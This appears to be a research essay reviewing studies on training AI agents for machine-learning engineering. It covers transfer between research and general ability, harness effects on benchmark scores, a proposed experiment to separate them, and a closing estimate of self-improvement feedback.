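Reinforcement learning on three machine-learning competitions can also improve a model's performance on others. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, introduced ExIt, a method that saves a model's partial solutions and uses them as new starting points. ExIt favors starting points from which some attempts succeed and others fail, because the model learns the most from them. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three MLE-bench competitions and tested it on three others. Given 16 rounds to revise its own code, the model scored an average of 4.2% before training,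 48.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 58.6% after ExIt.

Most of that gain appeared in the first answer. The ExIt model scored about 50% before any revision, compared with about 2% for the original. Revising added 8.4 points to the ExIt model's score and 9.1 to the score of the model with ordinary training. So the training mainly taught the model to write a good first program, and ExIt did not increase the benefit of revising.

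The experiment also showed some transfer between research tasks. The model could not learn one competition, about predicting which online requests for free pizza succeed, when trained on it alone, but could when trained on the other two competitions at the same time. Jiang and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and on tool use, but they trained each model in only one field and did not test transfer between fields.

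In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the larger of the two models in the RSI-Dojo experiment, and measured its medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite after each stage.

| Training so far | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.9% |
| Added general coding and tool use | 47.0% |
| Added research sessions from stronger models | 62.1% |
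| Added reinforcement learning | 72.7% |

The last stage gives a reward for an agent's recent decisions as soon as each experiment finishes, ranging from −1 for a crash the agent caused to about 2 for a gold medal. This stage added 10.6 points without a teacher, whereas two standard forms of reinforcement learning left the medal rate slightly lower than it was after imitation. The final model matched Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 in the same harness, although it is much smaller than Kimi K3.

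Other small models have caught up with larger ones. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a 30-billion-parameter model's medal rate by 24 points, to 12 points above that of the larger DeepSeek-V3.2. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a trained 3-billion-parameter model got the best final result on 8 of 12 MLE-bench tasks when compared with the frontier models from the benchmark's original 2024 runs.

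These results make it unlikely that engineering skill simply follows general ability. They are weaker evidence about research judgment, because a Kaggle competition provides the problem and the measure of success. In *Frontis-MA1*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar agent and concluded that it was better at optimizing solutions than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. They attribute this to a training signal that measures only the finished solution's score.

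Some evidence suggests that the learned skill extends beyond competitions. Du and colleagues asked their model to write a program that organizes how GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, solves competition mathematics problems. On problems from other years, GPT-4.1-nano got 43.7% right with this program and 23.3% with one written by the untrained model. The trained model also did better than the untrained one on 10 of 12 tasks that involved improving one part of an algorithm.

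In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained Qwen models on sessions from 555 generated research tasks, and their scores on MLGym, a research benchmark, rose by 6% to 9%. The gains shrank to about 3% when the teacher model was the open-weight Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-5. This smaller effect is harder to confirm, because the 8-billion-parameter model improved clearly in one of three test runs, stayed level in another and got worse in the third.

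### Better tools for the same model

A harness can raise research scores without changing the model. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the harness used by the agents in the RSI-Dojo experiment, a set of instructions and tools that fixes some choices in advance. For example, the agent has to use a particular training library and try a small run before a large one. With this harness, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2 to 26.9, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.1 to 19.6.

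GPT-5.4's gain is smaller than the difference between its two baseline scores, the one used to calculate the gain and the 19.0 it scored in the same kind of harness on the official leaderboard. Measured from 19.0, the gain would be 7.9 points, but about 5.5 of those come from function calling, where results vary widely between runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's larger gain is more convincing.

The tools can't replace skill that a model lacks. Yu and colleagues tried Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent and found that it performed poorly. The closely related model in the RSI-Dojo experiment scored only 13.08 with these tools before its training.

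The *TrainExplorer* framework also supplies some of the judgment. A planning agent draws on a library of more than 300 papers to list promising methods. Other agents then propose a change, carry it out and analyze the result. They change only one part of the training process at a time so they can tell what caused any improvement. GLM-5.2 scored 39.0 in *TrainExplorer*, compared with 31.7 in Claude Code. *TrainExplorer* improved scores on all seven target tests, and function calling accounts for 3.3 points of the 7.3-point difference.

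That put GLM-5.2 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, although GLM-5.2's ECI is about nine points lower. GLM-5.2 changed its overall strategy 37.5% of the time in this framework, compared with 9.5% in Claude Code. In a smaller test with one base model, the framework scored 37.8. The score fell to 32.5 without the planning stage and to 34.2 when agents could change several things at once.

Records of past experiments can help in a similar way. In simulated research projects with a fixed number of experiments, Wang and colleagues found that records from the same setting increased the best improvement by 15.8%, compared with 11.6% for records from other settings.

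A company's AI research could therefore speed up while the general ability of its models stayed the same. This wouldn't show that research skill is separate from general ability inside a model, because much of the added knowledge comes from papers and procedures written by people. Yang and colleagues measured the effects of training and the harness separately on MLE-Bench Lite. Training the model raised its medal rate from 39.4% to 60.6% in a fixed harness, and a stronger harness raised the trained model's rate to 71.2%.

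### Transfer in each direction

There is some evidence that general training improves engineering. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a model trained on many kinds of agent work but no software engineering. Its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real programming problems, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on a test of command-line tasks. These gains come from a single training run, so they could partly be due to chance.

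The second stage of Du and colleagues' experiment comes closer to research. General practice at coding and tool use raised the medal rate by 9.1 percentage points, or six more medals in 66 attempts. Research training and reinforcement learning then added 25.7 points, so about a quarter of the total gain came from general training. But the six extra medals could be due to chance, and coding is already a large part of machine-learning engineering. Practice at history or law would be a better test of whether general ability matters.

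The nearest evidence in the other direction comes from software engineering. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports that training on programming projects raised scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, by 0.67 points for one model and 1.57 for a larger one. On a test of 448 questions, these gains are three and seven more correct answers, well within the range of chance. Scores on short programming problems rose substantially.

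Training a model on some coding tasks improves its performance on others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) found gains on all six of its coding benchmarks. Scores rose by 7.6 to 20.0 points on the four released after the researchers had collected their training data. Together with the GPQA results, this suggests that agent training transfers well to similar tasks but very little to scientific knowledge. Training on machine-learning research might transfer in the same way, but it may also exercise reasoning that ordinary programming does not.

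Specialized training can make a model worse at other things. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) took models that had been trained on mathematics and tested them on coding, science, planning and following instructions. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others. An unchanged average score after research training could therefore hide transfer to some subjects and forgetting in others.

### An experiment that could settle the question

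A good experiment would start with one open-weight model, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and train four versions of it with equal computing power. The first would train on machine-learning research, the second on mathematics, science and law with no programming, and the third on ordinary software engineering. The fourth would train on a mixture like the model's original training data, to show how much any further training helps. All four would learn from their own attempts, so that none gained knowledge from a stronger model.

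The researchers would test every version before and after, with the same harness and reasoning effort. The research tests should include PostTrainBench and some quite different ones, such as TasteVal or predicting experimental results. The general tests should cover science, law, unfamiliar puzzles and office work, and be hard enough to leave room for improvement, unlike the older ones that Qin and colleagues used.

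| Hypothesis | After research training | After general training |
|---|---|---|
| One ability drives both | Research and general scores rise | Research and general scores rise |
| Research skill is separate | All research scores rise, general scores do not | Research scores do not rise |
| Research needs general ability but does not build it | Research scores rise, general scores do not | Research scores rise |
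| Research is mostly agentic skill | Research and office-work scores rise, science scores do not | Research scores hardly rise, but software training raises them |
| The gain is narrow practice | Only tests like the training tasks improve | Does not decide the matter |

The size of the changes matters as much as their direction. If one ability drives both kinds of score, research training that again adds about 17 points on PostTrainBench should also raise ECI by at least 8 points. A model that starts out getting roughly half the questions right on a general test would then gain about 16 to 39 points on it, depending on the test's slope. With 448 questions, the standard error for such a comparison is about 3 points, so even half of the predicted gain would be easy to see. Conversely, general training that raised ECI by 8 points should add about 7 to 17 points on PostTrainBench.

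These predictions use scores from frontier models, and the relation may differ for smaller ones. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would help check this. Each version would also need several training runs, because results vary by chance. With five runs of each version, PostTrainBench alone could take 5,600 H100-hours.

Yang and colleagues have released the weights of their trained 35B model, and the original Qwen model is also public. As a first step, anyone with a few GPUs could run both on a set of general benchmarks. Nearly equal scores would be good evidence that training can raise engineering skill without raising general capability, but would leave open whether general training also improves research.

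Gao and colleagues did not ask their trained model to improve a model of its own size, which they leave to future work. To test self-improvement, one could give the trained 35B agent the original 35B model and ask it to produce a better AI researcher. Their training raised the original model's PostTrainBench score from 13.08 to 29.95, so the agent's successor would have to score above 29.95 to count as progress. If it scored 35, the second gain would be about 5 points, compared with 17 for the first. That would be a feedback of about 0.3 on PostTrainBench's scale, and if each later gain were also 0.3 times the one before, scores would level off at around 37.
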